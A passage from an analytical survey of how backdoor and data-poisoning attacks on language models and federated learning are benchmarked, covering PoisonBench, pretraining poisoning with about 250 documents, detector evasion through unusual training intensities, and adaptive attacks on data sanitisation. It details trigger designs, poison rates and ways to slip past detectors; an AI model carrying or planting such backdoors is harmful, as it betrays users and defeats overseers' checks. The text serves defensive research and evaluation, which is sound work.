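For BadChain, part of the trend comes from how the attack is scored. The corrupted examples are meant to make the model multiply its answer to a school maths problem by 2.1. The strictest score counts only answers that equal 2.1 times the correct one, so a model has to solve the problem for the attack to count as a success. This score rose from 8.6% for Llama-2-7B to 84.4% for Llama-3-70B, but the models' accuracy without an attack also rose, from 21.2% to 88.5%. The share of answers containing the extra multiplication rose much less, from 82.5% to 99.2%.

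### A wrong baseline for the defences

Li and colleagues tested the seven defences only against data poisoning. The table below shows the average ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat for six of them. The seventh uses GPT-4 to spot triggered requests, which it did poorly when the attack aimed to make the model refuse.

| Defence | ASR, refusal (%) | ASR, jailbreaking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0 | 83.8 |
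| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2 | 85.7 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1 | 83.6 |
| CleanGen (replaces words that a second model finds much less likely) | 0.1 | 42.2 |
| CROW (fine-tunes the model to process text more consistently from layer to layer) | 4.7 | 85.6 |

The 84.2% ASR for jailbreaking without a defence comes from the benchmark's table of attacks. Its table of defences gives 96.1%, but the five numbers behind that average are identical to the attacks' scores for misclassifying film reviews, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. Five of the six defences seem to lower the ASR by at least ten points when compared with 96.1%, but make almost no difference when compared with 84.2%. Only CleanGen helped, and it still left the ASR at 42%.

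Li and colleagues think refusal backdoors are easier to remove because the planted answer is always nearly the same. Harmful answers vary with the request, so a defence has no single phrase to suppress.

The temperature result also needs careful interpretation. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next word, and the researchers searched for the value that worked best for each goal. A defender who can't measure ASR couldn't do this. For refusal they chose 3.0, which is high enough to make most models write nonsense. The table of defences doesn't show this damage because its only measure of quality is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives each token of a text. Changing the sampling temperature doesn't change the weights, so the reported perplexity is identical to that of the undefended model. A low ASR here may therefore reflect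 broken output, as with the ruined image classifiers described earlier.

### PoisonBench

Each example in preference data contains a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Fu and colleagues poison such data in two ways and measure the effect on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They mostly train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The latest version of their paper appeared at ICML in 2025.

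In *content injection*, the attacker wants the model to mention a particular name, such as Tesla or Trump. The attacker adds the trigger "What do you think?" to a request and uses GPT-4o-mini to insert the name into the preferred answer. Fu and colleagues poison 3% of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

*Alignment deterioration* makes answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, when the trigger is present. The attacker takes two answers that differ in that respect, swaps the labels "preferred" and "rejected", and adds the trigger. The attacker favours pairs of similar overall quality because swapped labels are harder to notice in them. The attacker poisons 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately on four qualities.

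For content injection, the two scores are

$$\text{AS} = f^{\text{trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \left|f^{\text{no trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}\right|$$

where $f^{\text{clean}}$ is how often an unpoisoned model mentions the name and the other two terms refer to the poisoned model. AS measures attack success and SS measures stealth. Subtracting the clean model's rate avoids the problem with Mistral described above. For alignment deterioration, a separate reward model rates the answers, and AS is the drop in the rating.

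The main finding is that larger models are not always more resistant. The next table lists the average AS (out of 100) for the six families that appear at several sizes in the benchmark's main results.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32) | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 (4, 14) | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
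| OLMo (1, 7) | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Llama-2 (7, 13) | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| Gemma-2 (2, 9) | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 (6, 9) | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

Content injection showed no consistent trend with model size, but alignment deterioration got worse as size increased in all six model families. Larger models may have had more room to decline, because their answers were probably better before poisoning.

The differences between models in the content-injection column are also less reliable than they look. Llama-2-7B mentioned Trump in 96% more of its triggered answers than the clean model did, but Tesla in only 4% more. The trigger matters just as much. On Llama-3-8B, the AS for Tesla was 6 with "What do you think?" and 97 with "SUDO". A model that looks resistant in the main table may only be resistant to a trigger that fits naturally into a conversation.

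### How the effect grows with the poison ratio

Fu and colleagues report that the logarithm of a name's frequency rises in a straight line with the poison ratio $r$. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

The formula suggests that small amounts of poison hardly matter in this case, contrary to their interpretation that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. With natural logarithms, it gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at a poison ratio of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Most of the increase occurs between ratios of 3% and 5%.

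The line can't hold in general either, since a frequency can't exceed 100%. For Trump on the same model, the fitted line gives 189% at a ratio of 3%. An S-shaped curve would make more sense.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor extends to unseen triggers. They added "Current year: 2022" or "2023" to the clean requests and "2024" or "2025" to the poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which were not in the training data. They call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once deployed. But the result shows only that the model learned a rule about dates, because the experiment didn't test whether the model distinguishes training from deployment.

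Researchers still use the benchmark's training pipeline. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) adapts it and poisons 10% of the preference pairs to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject comes up.

### A near-constant number of documents

HH-RLHF has roughly 160,000 training pairs, so a 3% poison rate means nearly 5,000 poisoned pairs. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied whether attackers need to maintain such a percentage as datasets grow.

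They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing power. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 24 settings with three runs each.

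A poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model is meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

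The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | about 12 billion | about 260 billion |
| 250 documents as a share of the tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

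In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smaller and the larger model. If the attacker had needed a fixed percentage of the training data, the larger model would have required over 20 times as many documents as the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues had earlier assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 155,000 documents of this length for the 13-billion-parameter model. A defender who relied on that figure would badly underestimate the risk.

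Experiments that used less compute support the same conclusion. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. With poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. When many of them were packed into the same training step, the attack needed more poisoned samples to succeed, perhaps because the model has to update its weights on poisoned data a certain number of times.

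They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack success rate. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave similar results.

### What the number does not establish

"Near-constant" is a rough description. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so the threshold could more than double between the smallest and largest models without changing either result. The training curves limit this possible variation somewhat, since the backdoors became effective at similar stages of training for all model sizes, especially with 500 documents.

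Larger models learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker, while more clean text may dilute the poison. These effects may cancel out in these experiments because the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size. Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but the study tested only ratios from half to double that.

No experiment used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so 250 documents may not be enough to poison a leading commercial model. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent taking malicious actions in certain situations, would need more poison. Their experiments on harmful requests used fine-tuning data, not pretraining data.

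The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Other researchers can't rerun the main experiment exactly, because the team withheld code and data that might help attackers.

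Some researchers still measure poisoning by percentage rather than count. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compare poison rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% and find that most attacks get stronger as the rate rises. They think this is because the training set contains more poisoned data. If so, the count may explain their result just as well as the rate does, and separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies them independently.

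### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

These studies use very different judges.

| Experiment | What counts towards success | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Perplexity rises after the trigger | A formula |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | The model answers a harmful request | GPT-4o |
| Fu and colleagues, content injection | The name appears in the answer | A text search |
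| Fu and colleagues, alignment deterioration | The answer gets a lower rating | The reward model ArmoRM |
| Li and colleagues, jailbreaking | The answer contains no refusal phrase | A list of keywords |
| Das and colleagues | The answer is negative about a topic | GPT-5-nano, on a scale of 0 to 10 |

Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it counts any answer without a listed phrase as a successful jailbreak, even gibberish. It can also miss harmful instructions that begin with "I'm sorry, but". A language model can assess the content of an answer, but its ratings may change when the provider updates the model.

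Errors by the judge matter most when the true ASR is low. If $s$ is the true ASR, $a$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $b$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured ASR is

$$\hat{s} = a s + b(1-s)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$ (invented values), a true ASR of 80% is measured as 73%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true ASR of 2% is measured as 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of that is error. Researchers can't use such a judge to rank two defences that leave ASRs of 2% and 5% unless they check a sample of the answers by hand.

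The scoring scale can also limit what an experiment can detect. Das and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat more positive or more negative about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and found positive bias much harder to plant. The original model's average negativity was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest score after any attack was 0.10. A judge that measures only negativity may give neutral and very positive answers nearly the same low score, so some of the attacks may have worked better than these scores indicate.

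Researchers can avoid judges by measuring probabilities instead. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* compares a poisoned model's probability of producing the attacker's preferred answer with its probability of producing the rejected one. The models learned the attacker's preference, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new requests. A high score on prepared answer pairs therefore doesn't mean users would see the behaviour equally often.

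### How hard the attacker trains the backdoor

Detectors are easier to test on classifiers, which don't need a judge. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round, half of which had backdoors. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, reconstruct the trigger. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 96% of the clean ones, while DBS caught 69% and cleared 83%. The third detector, a classifier trained on weight statistics, caught 69% and cleared 100%.

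NIST drew its training settings from a range of ordinary values. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can choose values outside that range, so Yan and colleagues trained their own backdoored models in three ways.

| | Moderate | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| End of training | When ASR reaches 70% | After 200 passes through the data | When ASR reaches 70% |

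The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, with two datasets (film reviews and hate speech) and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure). Testing three detectors on each combination gave 18 comparisons. In 12 of these, both aggressive and conservative training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the worst case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech dataset fell from 100% to 0%.

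The two strategies defeat trigger inversion in different ways. After conservative training, the search can still reach the real trigger, but the model's loss on the attacker's label there is about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so the detector doesn't flag it as a backdoor. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar texts, so the loss around the trigger is flat and the gradients no longer lead the search towards it. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further from their starting values than they moved in the models used to train the weight classifier.

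The detectors had problems even with ordinary settings. PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film-review models, although it had caught 81% in the TrojAI round. An average over a whole collection can hide failures like this.

The main comparison reports only how many backdoored models each detector caught, so it doesn't show how false alarms varied between the datasets. The experiment also covers only one small model and only attacks that cause wrong labels. Still, an attacker can easily change the learning rate, so a collection of models trained only with ordinary settings is too easy a test. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the detectors' training data.

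### What the 2026 defence papers test

Two papers from 2026 show which models and attacks researchers currently use. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* tests the existing defences CROW and CleanGen, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues) proposes a new defence.

| | Das and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned versions) |
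| Attacks | VPI, CBA, EmbedX, and backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning or DPO | BadNets, and triggers based on writing style or sentence structure |
| Attacker's goal | Biased answers on three topics | Mainly jailbreaking |
| Public checkpoints | Clean models, which the researchers backdoored themselves | Clean models, which the researchers backdoored themselves |
| Judge | GPT-5-nano | Keyword list, 99 requests |

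Iwahana and colleagues base their defense on the observation that different triggers with the same goal change a model's internal activity in similar ways. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. This should also weaken the unknown backdoor. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 1% for BadNets, from 93% to 7% for writing style and from 78% to 2% for sentence structure. Usefulness, as rated by GPT-4o, stayed about the same.

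CROW left the attack success rate between 76% and 91% on the same models, which fits its poor result for jailbreaking in BackdoorLLM. The two results are not fully independent, because Iwahana and colleagues built their experiments on BackdoorLLM's code and used the same kind of judge.

Their method requires the defender to know the attacker's goal. When they planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove an unknown jailbreaking backdoor. They did not test an attacker who knows the defence and designs a backdoor that changes the model's internal activity differently.

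Das and colleagues report that CROW and CleanGen both weakened the biased backdoors, but the defences either substantially reduced general ability or required a lot of extra computing. The researchers assume that the attacker built the model and could poison any share of its training data, a harder case than most defence papers consider.

The main base models in both papers have 7 or 8 billion parameters and came out between July 2023 and September 2024, so the results are evidence about fairly small chat models from two or three years ago. The BadNets attack dates from 2017, and the style and sentence-structure attacks date from 2021. Neither paper tests agents that use tools, in which a backdoor could trigger harmful actions as well as harmful text.

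## Benchmarks for federated learning

In the experiments described so far, one party trains the model and could, in principle, inspect the training data. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. The server averages these updates, applies them to the shared model, and sends the new version out for the next round. Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard.

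An attacker who controls some clients can poison their local data and let the normal software compute the updates. An attacker who has broken into the devices can also send false updates directly, which researchers call model poisoning.

### Averages and medians

In round $t$, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k$$

where $w_t$ stands for the shared model's weights, $\Delta_k$ for the change that client $k$ sends, $n$ for the number of clients in the round, and $\eta$ for the server's step size, which is often 1.

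Suppose five clients each send the server a change to a single weight. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The table shows what the server gets if the fifth sends an honest 1.0 or a false −20.

| Rule | Fifth client honest | Fifth client sends −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | −3.2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest values) | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Norm bounding (shrinks updates larger than 2 to size 2) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

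Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of false updates. For example, one false update can reverse the direction of the average but leave the median unchanged. The server applies the median and the trimmed mean to each weight separately, while norm bounding limits the length of a client's whole update. Krum, another common rule, also works on whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours. Its variant Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

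Averaging also helps an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. Because the server divides by $n$, a client that sends $n(w^* - w_t)$ can replace the shared model with $w^*$, a backdoored model of its choice, if the honest updates are close to zero and $\eta$ is 1.

### How many clients an attacker could control

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier tests had assumed far too many compromised clients. They compared the settings in papers on availability poisoning with those they considered plausible for a system that runs on phones.

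| | Earlier papers | Plausible on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Compromised clients, data poisoning | 20–50% | At most 0.1% |
| Compromised clients, model poisoning | 20–50% | At most 0.01% |

Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. At the researchers' suggested price of $25 per phone, these would cost over $6 billion, compared with $2.5 million for 0.01%. The two limits are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions among experts. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew such systems well but also had an interest in the answer.

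They then tested attacks at these shares. The next table gives the accuracy with plain averaging, as they report it in their introduction.

| Dataset | Clients (per round) | No attack (%) | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients (%) | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
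| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Some of these figures are doubtful. For FEMNIST, the results section gives a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, instead of 2 and 10. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so that result can't come from a fixed group of compromised devices.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is hard to reconcile with losses of 9 or 10 points from model poisoning, since they also write that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a real service.

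Their way of scoring also favours plain averaging. They record the best accuracy that the model reaches in any round, and by their own account a single false update can ruin a model that uses plain averaging. If a share $M$ of clients is compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is about

$$1-(1-M)^n$$

With $M$ at 0.01% and 50 clients per round, the chance that a round includes a false update is 0.5%, so about 200 rounds pass on average before the first one arrives. The score counts the accuracy reached by then, even if the model is useless afterwards. An operator who keeps old versions could go back to the best one, but the attack would still have ruined the training run. The paper mentions production systems with up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, the chance is 39%, and the first false update would typically arrive within two or three rounds. The researchers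 note that larger rounds strengthen this particular attack.

Their evidence for robust aggregation is much better. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point at plausible shares of compromised clients, and most lowered it by less than a point even with 1% compromised. They also ran model poisoning for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm bounding and not at all with the other two rules. Norm bounding also takes little compute, because the server only measures the length of each update. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 clients.

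These results cover only attacks on overall accuracy. The researchers note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in federated systems that use leading defences. They found that data poisoning had no effect, even on plain averaging, when the clients were a few dozen banks or hospitals. They did not test model poisoning in this setting, but argue that it is unlikely because such organisations have contracts with each other and maintain their software professionally.

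### Replies and later tests

The 2021 study designed and tested data poisoning attacks as well as model poisoning, and it included runs with 10% of clients compromised. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) are therefore wrong to say in *SoK* that it covers only model poisoning by small numbers of clients. They also object that it leaves the effect of larger groups unclear, but this doesn't address the study's main argument that larger groups are implausible.

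Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) support the earlier study in *Decoding FL Defenses*, but the two papers share two authors, so this isn't independent confirmation. Of the 50 defence papers they surveyed, only 24% tested a system with very many clients, of which the server picks a few each round. They tested such a system themselves, using posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow and picking 50 clients per round, and the attack had no effect on plain averaging.

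In most of their other experiments, however, Khan and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. This is 2,000 times the limit for model poisoning that two of them had proposed four years before. Researchers can keep following a convention despite the argument against it because dropping it would make their results harder to compare with older ones.

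### FLPoison and the other suites

Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison, which has 15 attacks and 17 defences. They ran every pair on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, 2,040 settings in all. Eight of the attacks use model poisoning to reduce accuracy. The other seven are targeted attacks, mostly backdoors. In these seven, compromised clients poison 20 of the 64 images in each training batch and sometimes also manipulate their updates.

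In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in the same direction as its own. DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most, and FLAME combines clustering, clipping and added noise. The following averages are for CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Accuracy under the eight accuracy attacks (%) | ASR under the seven targeted attacks (%) |
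|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| FLTrust | 72.0 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 69.8 | 17.6 |
| Median | 68.8 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 67.4 | 17.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6 | 8.6 |

FLTrust protects accuracy best, but targeted attacks against it still succeed 46% of the time. Multi-Krum protects accuracy least of the five robust rules but defends best against targeted attacks, so a paper that tests only one kind of attack could recommend the wrong rule for the other. FLTrust also needs clean data that resembles the clients' data. The server may not have such data, because federated learning is used to avoid collecting it.

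The targeted attacks differ greatly in strength, so the averages in the second column don't show how well any one attack worked. Across the defences on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 74% for BadNets but 5% for an attack that alternates between planting the backdoor and hiding it.

Crude attacks did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across 17 defences was 71.2% without an attack. Sending random noise reduced it to 50.3%, and reversing the sign of honest updates reduced it to 54.2%. "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), which hides small changes within the normal spread of updates, only reduced it to 70.1%. Khan and colleagues criticise the roughly 40% of defence papers that rely on crude attacks like the first two. These findings can both be right, because several of the 17 defences let large false updates through, which lowers the average, while a defence that blocks large updates may still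 fail against small ones. Zhang and colleagues think ALIE did badly because the formula for its main setting gave too small a value on CIFAR-10, so a better-tuned version might do more damage.

FLPoison assumes a high share of compromised clients. In a separate test on MNIST, the share ranged from 10% to 48%. Even the lowest value is 100 times the plausible limit for data poisoning. The tables have no error margins.

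For *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) ran about 1,500 trials with six attacks on accuracy, six aggregation rules and three datasets. Their software can search attack and defence settings automatically, which makes it easier to give every method the same amount of tuning. They conclude that earlier papers may have overrated their defences by testing them in too few settings.

*ByzFL* (2025), which presents a newer library, says that Blades reproduces its own paper's experiments but was not meant for others to build on. However, Li, Ngai and colleagues list extensibility as one of Blades' design goals, and the ByzFL team has an interest in promoting its own library. With ByzFL, researchers describe a whole experiment in one JSON file, and they can also apply its attacks and aggregation rules to ordinary arrays of numbers without running any training. That would make it easy to check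 a rule against a hand-worked example like the one above.

### How the data split changes the ranking

In a real system, one phone might hold mostly photographs of dogs and another mostly photographs of food. To imitate this, researchers usually draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller value of the parameter $\alpha$ makes the mixes more uneven. FLPoison uses 0.5, so its data are generally more uneven than those in the 2021 study, which used 1. About half of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used evenly split data, which makes poisoning easier to defend against.

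The next table shows average accuracy in FLPoison under the eight accuracy attacks. These results are for CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, in which clients send an update after every training step. Ranks are out of the 17 rules with results, including plain averaging.

| Rule | Even split (%) | Rank | Uneven split (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 75.4 | 1 | 69.3 | 1 |
| DnC | 75.2 | 2 | 52.3 | 7 |
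| Krum | 65.8 | 9 (tied) | 43.9 | 13 |
| Norm clipping | 65.8 | 9 (tied) | 63.5 | 2 |
| Plain averaging | 57.4 | 15 | 51.1 | 9 |

Krum beats plain averaging by eight points when the data is evenly split and loses to it by seven when the split is uneven. Krum and norm clipping (also called norm bounding) score the same on evenly split data but are almost 20 points apart on unevenly split data.

Much of Krum's loss of accuracy probably has nothing to do with the attacks. On unevenly split CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging and 46.9% for Krum, apparently without any attack. Krum keeps one client's update per round, and that client may have no pictures of several classes. The median has a milder version of the same problem. If a weight matters only for recognising birds and two of five clients have pictures of birds, the clients' updates to that weight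 might be 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. The average is 0.8, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing about birds from that round. A benchmark should therefore also report each rule's accuracy without an attack for every data split, as with defences for ordinary training.

Uneven data can also help the attacker. The MinMax attack pushes its false update as far as it can in a harmful direction while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Uneven data makes the honest updates differ more, so the attacker can push further. On MNIST with FedSGD, average accuracy under MinMax was 87.2% with an even split and 27.6% with an uneven one. Under random noise, accuracy rose from 58.0% with the even split to 66.2% with the uneven one, so the split also changes which of these two attacks does more damage.

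The training algorithm matters too. On the same uneven CIFAR-10 data, Multi-Krum reached 46.0% with FedSGD, five points below plain averaging. With FedOpt, in which clients train for longer before each upload, it reached 71.5%, almost 15 points above plain averaging.

### Who takes part and what the attacker sees

In FLPoison and Blades, every client takes part in every round. Li, Ngai and colleagues explain that robust rules normally assume an honest majority, which a random selection of clients might not have. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random, at least half of those picked will be malicious in about 2.5% of rounds. But this problem exists only because the tests assume so many malicious clients. If 0.1% of clients were compromised, a random selection of 50 would almost never have a malicious majority.

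Full participation also suits defences that would be hard to use on phones. Some methods detect attackers by comparing a client's update with its previous ones. Khan and colleagues point out that this fails when the server doesn't select the same client every round. A phone that takes part once in several months has no useful history of updates.

Suites also differ in what the attacker can see. Five of FLPoison's eight accuracy attacks, including ALIE and MinMax, use the honest clients' updates from the current round. Someone who controls a few phones would have to intercept those updates or estimate them from the phones' own data. Khan and colleagues give the attacker full access by default, while Shejwalkar and colleagues allow only the data on compromised devices. At the shares of compromised devices that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible, a round rarely includes more than one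 such device, so the attacker has little data for the estimate. An attack that does well in FLPoison may therefore be much weaker under Shejwalkar and colleagues' rules, even with the same dataset, network and share of compromised clients.

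## Testing defences against attackers who know them

Most of the attacks in the benchmarks described so far are older than the defences they are tested against, and were designed with other defences in mind or none. An adaptive attacker designs an attack against a particular defence, knowing its method, code and usual settings. The attacker does not necessarily know the defender's random choices or private data, such as the clean images used for a check.

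Attackers can often learn how a defence works from its code, since about four-fifths of the audited defence papers release theirs. Someone who learns that a company uses a published filter can run the same filter themselves and see which poisoned examples get through.

### Who commits first

How much this knowledge is worth depends on who has to commit first.

| Attacker's position | Last chance to change the attack | What adapting means |
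|---|---|---|
| Posts poisoned data online | Before the victim downloads it | Foreseeing the defence |
| Releases a finished model | At release | Trying the model on known detectors first |
| Hosts the model, or sends updates in federated learning | None while the access lasts | Watching the defence and responding |

In the first case the trainer may adapt later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied an example in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Tools such as LowKey and Fawkes (downloaded more than 500,000 times) slightly alter photographs before people post them. A face-recognition model trained on the altered photographs should then fail to recognise the same people in unaltered ones. As with unlearnable examples, the victim is the company that collects the pictures.

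The company can get round the protection in two ways, both of which the researchers demonstrated. It can run the public tool itself and train a model on altered faces until the alterations no longer affect it. It can also wait for a later recognition model, which may ignore alterations optimised against older ones. The protection fails if even one future method defeats it. If five later methods each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, a photograph would stay protected against all five only 33% of the time.

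A company that unknowingly trains on poisoned data gains much less from being able to choose its defence after the attacker has acted. A backdoored model can do harm from the day the company deploys it, and a filter published two years later doesn't undo that harm. The company also has no reason to switch methods while nothing looks wrong. Testers should therefore assume that the attacker foresaw the defence, unless the defender really does keep her choice of defence open.

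### The steps of a sound test

An adaptive test has four steps.

1. Identify the signal that the defence relies on. Wu and colleagues list several that existing detectors use, including unusual activity inside the network, a training loss that falls unusually fast, and a mismatch between an image and its label.
2. Look for poison that lacks this signal but still does what the attacker wants.
3. Confirm that the attack works when the victim trains in the ordinary way with no defence.
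4. Report results for several poison budgets and say how much effort went into the attack.

Testers can easily skip the third step, and the invented numbers below show why they shouldn't.

| ASR without the defence (%) | ASR with the defence (%) | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85 | The defence fails against this attack |
| 90 | 3 | The defence stops this attack, though another might work |
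| 4 | 3 | Nothing, because the attack was already broken |

Readers can't distinguish the last two rows by the second column alone. The results in the first two rows also differ in how much they prove, because one working attack refutes a claim that a defence is secure, while a failed attack rules out only that attack. This is why the fourth step is about effort, since a defence that survives a month of attempts by a skilled team has passed a harder test than one that survives an afternoon.

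### Poison that looks ordinary

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) followed this logic in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They used availability poisoning to attack linear classifiers protected by filters that delete unusual points before training. The filters identified these points by measures such as distance from the centre of their class, distance from their nearest neighbours, or training loss.

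In outline, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(\hat\theta;\, D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_p \subseteq F, \quad |D_p| \le \varepsilon\,|D_c|$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poison, $\hat\theta$ the model trained on both, $L$ its loss on test data, $\varepsilon$ the budget, and $F$ the set of points that the filter lets through. The constraint $D_p \subseteq F$ makes the attack adaptive. Without it, the search tends towards extreme points, which do the most damage each but are also the ones that a filter deletes.

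The researchers also placed the poisoned points close together. Suppose a filter scores each point by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. A single outlier gets a high score because it is far from every other point. If twenty outliers are in the same place, each has a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the filter gives them lower scores than most of the clean data.

With added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. The same defences defeated earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them, so a test with only those attacks would have made the defences look secure. However, the attacker knew a great deal, including the clean training data. Linear classifiers also take little compute to retrain and are easy to analyse, which made a thorough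 search possible.

### Poison that doesn't form a cluster

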